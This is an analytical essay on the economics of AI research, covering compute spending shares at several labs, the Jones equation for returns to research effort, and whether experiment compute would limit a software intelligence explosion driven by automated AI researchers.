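Only a small share of research compute goes into the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or roughly $500 million of $5 billion. The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

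Denain and Wu could make the same comparison for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each final training run as

cost = operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. They assumed it was between 15% and 35% for pre-training and lower for reinforcement learning, and that each chip-hour cost $1.50 to $3.00. They compared each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development before its release. Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai, which spent $216 million in the year to mid-2025, and 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million in the year to September.

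The evidence is mixed on whether followers need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on Hailuo, a video model whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess to within a factor of ten. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. This is a lower limit because the total still includes the cost of Hailuo's experiments.

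These are shares of spending, which probably differ from shares of operations. Chips are idle more often during experiments, while jobs wait, fail or need debugging, so final training runs perform more operations per dollar. Their share of all operations is likely somewhat above 10%.

Whitfill and Wu used a very different figure, from a press report that OpenAI spent only a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Both figures could be right if "training" in that report included large runs that never led to a release. Whitfill and Wu applied this one-to-three ratio to every company and year in their data, so research compute in their data grows exactly as fast as training compute. They call this a significant limitation. Nobody has published research's share of compute at one frontier lab over several years, so the assumption is hard to test.

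### Salaries and compute

The labs spend more on compute than on staff. Epoch AI compiled expenses for Anthropic from press reports and for MiniMax and Z.ai from their public filings. The shares below are calculated from those figures.

| Company and period | Research and training compute | Compute for serving customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30%, including other costs | in the staff figure |
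| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The Anthropic row is an estimate based on projections made near the end of the year, which implied $6.8 billion of compute spending. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) later reported leaked figures of $7.3 billion for infrastructure, close to the estimate.

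Staff account for 25% of the research budget at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, if that budget is taken as all spending except the cost of serving customers and "other" costs. At Anthropic the share is at most 41%, since the staff figure includes other costs. All three shares are probably too high, because they count the salaries of salespeople and managers as research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

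Cunningham and colleagues use these shares to combine the growth of the separate inputs into the growth of research effort:

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

Each g is a growth rate and each S is a share of research spending, for research labour (L), experiment compute (E) and research inference compute (K). The formula relies on labs spending sensibly. If another dollar spent on chips bought more progress than another dollar spent on salaries, a lab would do better to move money into chips until the two were equal. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. If a lab misjudges what its inputs are worth, the shares reflect its beliefs rather than the actual elasticities.

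No lab has published its spending on research inference compute, but it was probably small until coding agents came into wide use, so a calculation for earlier years can leave it out. If a third of the budget goes to staff, which grows 2.5x a year, and two-thirds goes to experiment compute, which grows 3x, research effort grows at a continuous rate of 0.92/3 + 1.10 × 2/3 = 1.04, or 2.8x a year. A labour share of 25% gives 2.9x and a share of 41% gives 2.8x, because the two inputs have grown at similar rates. Uncertainty about cost shares therefore has little effect on estimates of past growth, but it would have a large effect if one input began to grow much faster than the other.

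### Inputs and efficiency compared

| Quantity | Factor per year | Growth rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, OpenAI and Anthropic | 2x to 3x | 0.69 to 1.10 | Total headcount, 2022–2025 |
| Staff, Google DeepMind | 1.4x | 0.34 | Total headcount, sparse data |
| Experiment compute | about 3x (2.3x to 4x) | 1.10 (0.83 to 1.39) | World chip stock, OpenAI's fleet and research spending |
| Training compute | 4x to 5x | 1.39 to 1.61 | Leading models since 2010 |
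| Algorithmic efficiency, older estimate | 3x | 1.10 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Ho's best guess | 10x | 2.30 | All stages of training, recent years |

Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have grown at similar rates. Past software progress came from labs that doubled or tripled their staff and roughly tripled their compute for experiments every year.

Efficiency and research effort grew at similar rates only if efficiency grew 3x a year. If efficiency grew 10x a year, it grew more than twice as fast as research effort. The periods also differ, since the 3x estimate ends in 2023 and most of the headcount data begin in 2022. Because staff, experiments and training runs all grew together, we can't tell from the historical record how much each contributed to efficiency, or how quickly efficiency would have risen if a lab had stopped hiring and buying chips.

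## How much research labour a given pace of progress requires

Economists who study innovation use an equation that links research effort to progress. It lets us estimate how fast effort, and therefore labour, would have to grow to sustain a given pace of software progress. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies, and researchers have since applied it to computer chips, crops, chess programs and AI.

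### The Jones equation

Applied to AI, the equation is

new efficiency per unit of time = R^λ A^(1−β)

where R is research effort and A is algorithmic efficiency. The full version also has a constant, which only sets the units.

The exponent λ measures crowding. People who do research at the same time may duplicate each other's work, so doubling the effort may produce less than twice as many discoveries. If λ = 1, there is no crowding. If λ = 0.5, a lab that doubles its effort gets about 1.4 times as many discoveries, and it must quadruple its effort to get twice as many. A meta-analysis cited in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found fairly strong crowding in research generally.

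The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = R^λ / A^β

If β = 0, a team of constant size can keep efficiency growing at the same rate forever. If β = 1, the team adds the same absolute amount of efficiency each year. For example, efficiency might rise from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, so annual growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. With β = 0.5, the growth rate falls by 42% each time efficiency triples. For any β above zero, efficiency growth slows if a lab holds its research effort constant.

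### Why steady progress needs growing effort

Taking logarithms of the last equation and following the result over time gives

growth rate of g_A = λ g_R − β g_A

The term λ g_R is the gain from growing effort, and β g_A is the loss from ideas becoming harder to find. If the gain is larger, software progress speeds up. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the loss grows until it equals the gain. If the loss is larger, progress slows until the two are equal. In either case, the pace settles where

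g_A = (λ/β) g_R = r g_R

The returns to research effort, r, therefore equal both λ/β and the ratio of the two growth rates. The long-run pace depends on λ and β only through this ratio, but their separate values determine how quickly a lab reaches that pace.

If effort grows at a steady exponential rate, efficiency eventually does too. Suppose r = 1 and a lab raises the growth of its effort from 3x a year to 9x. Efficiency growth will gradually rise from 3x a year to 9x and then stay there. For progress to keep speeding up, the growth rate of effort must keep rising. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, that rise has to come from labour.

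### A one-off jump in effort

Suppose a lab deploys AI researchers that multiply its total research effort by ten overnight. Effort and efficiency had both been tripling every year, and after the jump effort again triples every year, starting from the higher level. Let λ and β both be 0.5, values chosen only for illustration.

Progress immediately becomes 10^0.5, or 3.2, times as fast. The speed-up then fades:

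| Years after the jump | Pace compared with the old trend | Efficiency growth over the past year | Efficiency compared with its old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2x | 3x | 1x |
| 1 | 1.65x | 11x | 3.7x |
| 2 | 1.30x | 4.9x | 6.0x |
| 3 | 1.15x | 3.8x | 7.5x |
| 5 | 1.05x | 3.2x | 9.1x |

These figures come from an exact solution that Erdil and colleagues derive for the equation. The increase in A^β over any period is proportional to the total of R^λ over that period. With β = 0.5, A^β is the square root of efficiency. In a normal year, efficiency would have risen from 1 to 3 and its square root from 1 to 1.73, a gain of 0.73. After the jump, the gain is 3.2 times as large, which takes the square root to 3.31 and efficiency to 11.

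Efficiency eventually settles at ten times what it would have been without the jump, and its growth returns to 3x a year. At that rate, a tenfold lead is worth 2.1 years of progress. The length of this lead doesn't depend on r, because the jump gives the lab the effort it would otherwise have had 2.1 years later. With λ = β = 1, the pace would jump to ten times its old level and fall to 1.4 times that level within a year, but the lab would end up with the same lead.

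A single large deployment of automated AI researchers could therefore produce a year of very fast progress without changing the long-run trend. Someone who measured progress only in that year could easily mistake the jump for the start of a lasting acceleration.

### Labour growth needed to match compute

Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year. At 4.5x, software progress has to exceed a continuous growth rate of 1.50 a year (ln 4.5). By the formula for steady growth, research effort must then grow at a rate of 1.50 / r, which is 20x a year if r = 0.5, 4.5x if r = 1, and 2.1x if r = 2.

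Labour has to grow faster than this if experiment compute, the other main part of research effort, grows more slowly. As before, we can weight each input by its share of research spending. Suppose that r = 1, labour's share is one third, and experiment compute grows 3x a year. Then

1.50 = g_L × 1/3 + 1.10 × 2/3

so g_L is about 2.3, and labour must grow about 10x a year. If experiment compute stopped growing, labour would have to supply all the growth in effort. Its growth rate would have to be three times 1.50, or about 91x a year.

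| Returns to research effort, r | Required growth of effort | Labour growth if experiment compute grows 3x | Labour growth if experiment compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20x | 920x | 8,300x |
| 1 | 4.5x | 10x | 91x |
| 2 | 2.1x | 1.06x | 9.5x |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and small changes in the assumptions can change them a lot. With r = 1 and experiment compute growing 3x a year, research labour must grow 15x a year if its share of spending is 25%, and 8x if its share is 41%. If experiment compute doesn't grow, those requirements rise to 410x and 39x. The calculation also assumes that labour's share of spending stays the same however plentiful labour becomes. If extra researchers become less useful when they have to wait for experiments, labour must grow even faster.

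In the row for r = 2, software is already outpacing compute, because effort growing 3x a year implies efficiency growing 9x a year. Anson Ho's best guess for efficiency growth is close to that, at 10x a year. AI companies therefore still need a large increase in labour growth to outpace compute if efficiency is growing 3x a year, but not if it is growing 10x a year.

Even keeping the current pace of progress could require labour to grow faster if growth in experiment compute slows. With r = 1 and experiment compute growing 3x a year, labour must also grow 3x a year to keep efficiency growing 3x. If compute growth slowed to 2.5x, the recent rate for newly sold chips, labour would have to grow 4.3x. If experiment compute stopped growing, labour would have to grow 27x.

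The fastest-growing companies have expanded their staff 2x to 3x a year, so a lab whose research labour grew 10x a year would have to get that growth mainly from automation. After three years, the lab would have 1,000 times its original research labour. If its staff had grown 2.5x a year, there would be about 16 times as many of them, doing less than 2% of the work.

### Returns to research in other industries

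*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity would stay constant if β were zero and there were no crowding, but it fell in nearly every case the paper examined.

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The productivity of research on crop yields has fallen by about 5% a year. Across the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Clancy's OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable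 agreement that constant research effort does not deliver constant progress when researchers measure progress this way.

Ideas can become harder to find even where r is high. Transistor density grew about 35% a year, while the productivity of chip research fell 6.8% a year. Since density growth was steady, the number of researchers must have been growing at about 6.8% a year. This makes r about 35 / 6.8, or 5, meaning that each doubling of research effort brought about five doublings of transistor density. For the US economy, the estimate that Bloom and his co-authors published in 2020 implies an r of about 0.32, or about a third of a doubling in productivity for each doubling of research effort. Both the chip industry and the economy need more and more researchers to sustain the same growth rate.

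Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data for the US economy and found a similar value of r, about 0.25. But the number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose so steadily that the correlation between them was 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data held only about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. The team could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The estimate of r is reasonable if more researchers do produce more progress, but that assumption has to come from outside the data. AI has the same problem, because staff, compute and efficiency have all grown together.

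### Returns to software research

Chess provides better data because Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has a public record of its playing strength and of the tests its developers ran on proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day. They converted gains in playing strength into the extra computing time an older version would have needed to match the newer one. From 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024, they estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

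Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23%) gives 2.4, nearly three times the fitted r of 0.83. The ratio equals r only once growth has settled down. If r is 0.83, growth of 23% a year in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, so much of the measured pace of progress would have been temporary.

The same error could affect estimates for AI. The simple ratio overstates r if efficiency growth has been slowing towards its long-run rate, and understates r if efficiency growth has been speeding up, as some of the data since 2024 suggest.

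For four other kinds of software, the team had only the average rate of efficiency growth and the number of people publishing papers in each field. They started with a range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it using this one observation per field.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
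| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |

Most of the intervals include values above and below 1, and they don't account for uncertainty about whether author counts measure research effort at all. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, puts more weight on chess because the chess data are the best. But chess may be a poor guide to AI research, which depends on much larger and more expensive experiments. The Stockfish result may also reflect reverse causation, since developers may run more tests when a line of work already looks promising.

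*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If each doubling of software takes three times as much research as the one before, r is ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63. If each takes 1.5 times as much, r is 1.7. When research effort grows at a steady exponential rate, cumulative research eventually grows at the same rate, so this definition gives the same r as the ratio of growth rates.

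They started from estimates like those for image recognition. They raised r by up to 2x because training efficiency does not include gains from post-training or from methods that let models think faster, and by up to another 2x because better software can also give models abilities that efficiency measures miss. This brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed amount of hardware, because past researchers had more computing power each year and could make the easy improvements that became available at each new scale.

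The adjustments are rough judgements and are easy to apply twice. Ho's estimate of 10x a year already includes post-training, so adding the first adjustment to an r calculated from it would count post-training twice. The reduction for fixed hardware also overlaps with the cost-share calculation, which already accounts for frozen experiment compute by giving labour only a third of the weight. This cuts the return to labour alone from r to r/3, a larger reduction than Eth and Davidson chose.

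### How the assumed pace of efficiency growth changes r

For AI itself, the growth of efficiency is probably the largest source of uncertainty. In the table, research effort always grows 3x a year, and only the assumed growth of efficiency changes.

| Assumed efficiency growth per year | Implied r | Effort growth needed to match compute at 4.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.4 | 59x |
| 2x | 0.6 | 11x |
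| 3x | 1.0 | 4.5x |
| 6x | 1.6 | 2.5x |
| 10x | 2.1 | 2.1x |

Published estimates of efficiency growth cover this whole range, so they are consistent with either strongly diminishing or more-than-proportional returns. The more plausible figures for frontier AI, 3x and 10x, give an r of about 1 to 2.

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. A narrow measure, such as the staff of a few young companies, can grow much faster than a broad one, such as everyone working on language models, because it starts from a smaller base. If the relevant effort had grown 2x a year rather than 3x, efficiency growth of 3x a year would imply an r of 1.6 instead of 1.

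### Problems with the data and the model

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill examined these problems in 2025. They first estimated r for language models from the number of published papers and found a central value above 1. This count misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to research on image recognition.

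They also tried using the staff and compute of OpenAI since late 2022. Its compute spending had grown at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. With two-thirds of the weight on compute and efficiency growing 3x a year, this gives

r = 1.1 / (1.3 × 2/3 + 0.85 × 1/3) = 0.96

But OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of the leading companies, so including academia would reduce the growth of effort and raise r. It is unclear how much r would rise, since many academic ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models.

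Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the Jones equation can describe a sudden, very large increase in the number of AI researchers. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, and it has no limit on how much research can happen at once. If effort rose a million-fold overnight in the earlier example, where λ and β are 0.5, progress would immediately become 1,000 times as fast, and efficiency would triple in about 12 hours. In practice, many experiments would take longer than that to finish, and some could not begin until researchers had seen the results of others. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra effort can achieve, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

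The equation also treats an improvement in researchers' ability as if it were an increase in their number. A million copies of a weak model might contribute almost nothing to AI research, and one exceptional researcher might find something that a thousand average ones would miss. Past growth in staff numbers is therefore a poor guide to how much a more intelligent AI system would add.

Ho and Whitfill think we would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of past trends. One experiment would separate gains due to better data from gains due to better algorithms, which Patel and Han have since attempted with small models. Another would compare the progress of researchers given randomly chosen compute budgets. A third would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers could make progress with less experiment compute.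 But testing this at the scale of the largest models requires a training run that only a few companies can afford.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar experiment in which labs would randomly vary the compute and labour each team gets, perhaps using AI systems for the extra labour. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The last answer would give a rough estimate of λ, because doubling both inputs doubles research effort and should multiply the immediate pace of progress by 2^λ. If managers expected to progress 1.5 times as fast, λ would be about 0.6.

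## When experiment compute limits what labour can do

The labour requirements so far assume that labour keeps a third of the weight in research effort however plentiful it becomes. If so, a lab that can't run more experiments can always compensate by adding enough researchers. People who train large models have reason to doubt this, because they often can't tell whether a change will help until they try it at scale. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small models but not in large ones. Other ideas pay off only in large models. Training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, so researchers with nothing bigger to experiment on could not have shown that the idea was worth pursuing.

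### A ceiling on research effort

Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can partly replace each other:

R = (αL^ρ + (1−α)E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here research labour L and experiment compute E are multiples of their present amounts, so L, E and research effort R all start at 1. The weight α is the percentage rise in effort from a 1% rise in labour at that starting point. The exponent ρ sets how easily labour can replace experiments, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ:

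σ = 1/(1−ρ)

If ρ = 1, either input can fully replace the other. If ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes L^α E^(1−α), the constant-weight case used in the earlier calculations. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, and extra labour adds little when experiments are scarce.

If experiment compute stays at 1 while labour grows, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and research effort approaches (1−α)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5, that limit is 0.5^(−5), so research effort cannot exceed 32 times today's level, however much labour grows.

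| ρ | σ | Effort with 10x labour (α = 0.5) | Effort with 1,000x labour (α = 0.5) | Ceiling (α = 0.5) | Ceiling (α = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 32x | none | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 18x | 1,024x | 58x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x | 7.6x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.7x | 2.8x |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x | 1.5x |

Tom Davidson sets labour's weight, α, at 0.5 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Labour's share of research spending suggests a value nearer one third, which lowers the ceiling on research effort at ρ = −0.2 from 32x to 7.6x. Davidson also treats this ceiling as a limit on the pace of progress, which is right only if researchers never duplicate each other's work. With crowding of λ = 0.5, 32 times the effort would make progress only 5.7 times as fast.

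A negative ρ also means that labour's weight shrinks as labour outgrows experiment compute:

labour's weight = αL^ρ / (αL^ρ + (1−α)E^ρ)

The growth rate of effort is still a weighted average of the growth rates of the two inputs, but the weight shifts over time towards the slower-growing one. With constant weights and r = 1, software progress would match training compute growing 4.5x a year if labour grew 10x a year and experiment compute grew 3x. With α = 1/3 and ρ = −0.2, the same input growth rates make effort grow 4.5x a year at first, 3.8x after three years, 3.5x after five and 3.2x after ten. The rate keeps falling towards 3x, the growth factor of experiment compute.

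Faster growth in labour would only postpone this. For effort to grow 4.5x a year while experiment compute grows 3x, the ratio of effort to experiment compute must rise 1.5x a year. That ratio can rise at most 7.6-fold, so after five years no amount of labour could sustain this growth. If experiment compute stopped growing, that point would come after 16 months. More generally, Ho and Whitfill (2025) conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that if sustained growth requires both labour and experiment compute, and experiment compute isn't growing quickly, effort ends up proportional to experiment compute in the long run, whatever the value of r.

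A lab could still make a large one-off gain. Suppose r = 1, experiment compute keeps growing 3x a year and labour suddenly becomes unlimited. With a ceiling of 32x, efficiency eventually settles at 32 times what it would otherwise have been, a lead of 3.2 years at the old pace. With a ceiling of 7.6x, the lead is 1.8 years.

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. If a lab moves a fifth of its experiment compute to running AI researchers, every ceiling in the table falls by a fifth. Tadepalli accepts that experiments could become a bottleneck, but leaves the question of how to divide compute among its uses to future research.

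### Estimates from four AI labs

Epoch AI researchers at first borrowed a value of ρ from US manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated that σ between labour and capital is about 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. According to Davidson, economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With α = 0.5, this range implies ceilings from about 2x to 100x.

Whitfill and Wu made a first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Eleven of the observations were for DeepMind.

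Their method relies on changes in relative prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a lab that minimises its costs buys more compute per employee, and the size of the change reveals σ. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. With σ = 0.5, the lab raises compute per employee by 1.4x, with σ = 1 by 2x, and with σ = 2 by 4x. In logarithms, this is a straight line with slope σ:

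ln(experiment compute / staff) = σ ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Wages came from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices came from cloud rental rates, adjusted for the speed of the chips each company was probably using.

This first version gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs had bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can easily replace another. A σ of 2.58 corresponds to a ρ of 0.61, which would mean that labour alone could keep raising research effort without limit.

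The second version counts experiments instead of operations. A lab that trains larger models may need larger experiments to learn what will work in them. Whitfill and Wu therefore defined the number of near-frontier experiments as

x × experiment compute / training compute

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If experiments a thousandth the size of the final training run are informative enough, x is 1,000. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive even though compute has become cheaper. If the price of compute falls 31% a year while training runs grow 4.5x, an experiment at a fixed fraction of the frontier costs 3.1 times as much each year. The labs kept paying, and experiments took a growing share of their spending, as happens when companies can't easily replace an input that is becoming more expensive.

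The second estimate of σ was −0.10. Its standard error was 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 | −0.10 |
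| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local skilled wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is an exception. It is about one standard error below 1, so it is consistent with both weak complements and the constant-weight case. The evidence that labour can easily replace raw compute therefore depends on how they calculate the price of compute.

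Each version has a serious problem. If raw compute were the right measure of experiments, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. The second version depends more heavily on the assumed one-to-three ratio of research to training compute, which keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. An error in that ratio wouldn't affect the slope if it were the same every year, but if the actual ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain its close fit to the data (an R² of 0.98).

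The ratio seems to be similar across developers, though the evidence is limited. Final training runs took roughly a tenth of research compute spending at both OpenAI and Z.ai, although OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times as large. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar split for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Developers with very different budgets seem to scale their experiments roughly in proportion to their final runs, as one would expect if useful experiments had to grow with the final model. But a budgeting habit could produce the same pattern, and similar ratios across companies don't show that the ratio stayed constant for a decade.

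Both versions have other weaknesses. The sample is small, the staff figures include people who do no research, and the method treats all workers as equally skilled. The companies all expanded while compute was getting cheaper, so anything else that changed steadily over the decade could have affected the slope. Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and six colleagues now call the results inconclusive. They single out the unresolved question of whether larger training runs increase the need for experiment compute.

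### Ways to get more from the same chips

Davidson thinks experiment compute will probably limit software progress eventually, but only after a large acceleration. His preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, rests on a judgement about how much faster progress could go with unlimited researchers and today's chips, a situation nobody has observed. Based on conversations with AI researchers, he considers a maximum speed-up below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible. If α = 0.5, a maximum of 10x implies a ρ of −0.3, and 30x implies −0.2. If α = 1/3, the values are −0.18 and −0.12.

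The value of ρ within this range matters before labour has grown about 100,000-fold, which is when Davidson says it starts to make much difference. At 1,000 times today's labour and α = 0.5, effort is 32 times today's level if ρ = 0, but only 10 times if ρ = −0.2.

Plentiful researchers could get more from the same chips by choosing experiments better, planning each run more carefully, stopping failing runs early and optimising their software. Some of these gains have known limits. If experiments use 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, as Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training, perfect utilisation would yield only three to seven times as much computing. Choosing experiments better has no such obvious limit, but there is no good measurement of how much better the choices could be.

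Researchers could also run smaller experiments. If AI systems learned to predict the results of large runs from experiments a tenth of the present size, a lab could run ten times as many. But the most valuable ideas may be the hardest to test in small experiments. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a summary of the team's work).

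Davidson's best evidence for smaller experiments comes from the past decade. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must have fallen, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. At recent growth rates of 3x a year for research compute and 4.5x for training runs, the number of experiments at any fixed fraction of frontier size would fall by a third each year, or by 87% in five years. Such a fall is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero. But the world total may be the wrong measure, because the leading labs took a growing share of the chips and may have kept their own number of large experiments steady.

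Better algorithms also let each experiment use less compute. If efficiency triples, the same chips can run three times as many experiments on models of a given capability. Replacing E in the formula with A × E accounts for this, and the ceiling then rises as software improves. Davidson argues that this undermines the whole objection, because experiments would no longer be a fixed input.

The argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a lab also uses its better algorithms in the final training run, so the final model improves as much as the experimental ones. The number of experiments the lab can run at a given fraction of the final model's size therefore stays the same. The lab could study models of last year's capability with ever less compute, but it would learn less and less about its newest models.

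Efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment needs, which also changes the estimate of r. Suppose efficiency and experiment compute each grew 3x a year, so that the number of fixed-capability experiments grew 9x. If staff grew 2.5x a year and had a third of the weight, then counting experiments instead of raw compute raises the growth in research effort from 2.8x to 5.9x a year. The implied r falls from 1.1 to 0.6. A forecast that counts these compute savings as extra research effort must therefore use the lower r, because past progress benefited from them too.

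### Doubts about the formula

Davidson also questions whether estimates from the wider economy apply to AI research. Studies of ρ typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital. Automating AI research could change the ratio of labour to experiment compute by a factor of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust any precise estimate of the ceiling, but the true ceiling could be lower as well as higher.

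Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but eventually find methods that suit their new mix of labour and capital. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might adjust this way in days or weeks. However, finding new research methods may take many experiments. And in most economies capital has grown alongside output, so long-run data from them is poor evidence about what happens when one input stays fixed.

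The economic estimates also describe companies that hire more workers rather than more skilled ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster a lab would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If better judgement lets a lab learn more from each experiment, skill could partly replace compute in a way that headcount can't. But the answers are guesses, and they compare two hypothetical labs, neither of which has a real lab's mix of staff.

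Finally, Davidson argues that a lab needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend heavily on experiments. It might improve training data or the software that lets a model use tools, for example. Chan and colleagues likewise list algorithmic progress that needs no experiments among the possible ways around a compute shortage. This works if the routes are alternatives, but not if they are parts of the same process. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which two necessary processes each use compute:

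1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two processes start out equally efficient and AI makes the second infinitely efficient, overall efficiency only doubles, because the first still uses as much compute as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall.

The evidence doesn't support a single value of ρ. The past decade counts against the strictest form of the bottleneck, in which extra labour is worthless without more near-frontier experiments. The replies give weaker support to the claim that ρ is close enough to zero for labour to grow thousands-fold without experiments becoming scarce.

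### Gains that need larger training runs

Experiment compute may limit how quickly researchers find efficiency improvements. The benefit of each improvement may also depend on how much compute the lab has for training. The MIT-led experiments on small models suggest that the main efficiency gains are larger in larger training runs. If that holds, a lab with fixed training compute would gain less from each discovery than a lab whose training compute was growing.

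Ho argues that this makes past estimates of r too high, because they attribute to research effort gains that came from training larger models with existing methods. He knows of no model of a software intelligence explosion that includes growth in training compute as a source of software progress. His higher estimate of efficiency growth, 10x a year, raises r and so makes such an explosion more likely. But he came to think it less likely overall, because he expects the bottlenecks to be strong.

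In principle, researchers could get around the training-compute limit by finding methods that make much better use of existing training runs, or by accumulating many gains that don't depend on scale. Ho thinks both are probably hard, since otherwise people would already have found more of these methods. Better data may be an easier route, especially better reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which developers train models by trial and error. But these gains could depend on scale too.

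Ho gives about a 15% chance of roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of a very similar outcome, a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. Their forecasts overlap even though they disagree about how strong the bottlenecks are.

Davidson has accepted part of the training-compute argument, and compared two measures of efficiency in image recognition as evidence that progress may be slower at a fixed scale. OpenAI followed one fixed level of capability and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI found a doubling every nine months. If scale explained the whole difference, the growth rate at fixed capability would be 44% lower. But the two studies also used different methods, which may explain some of the gap.

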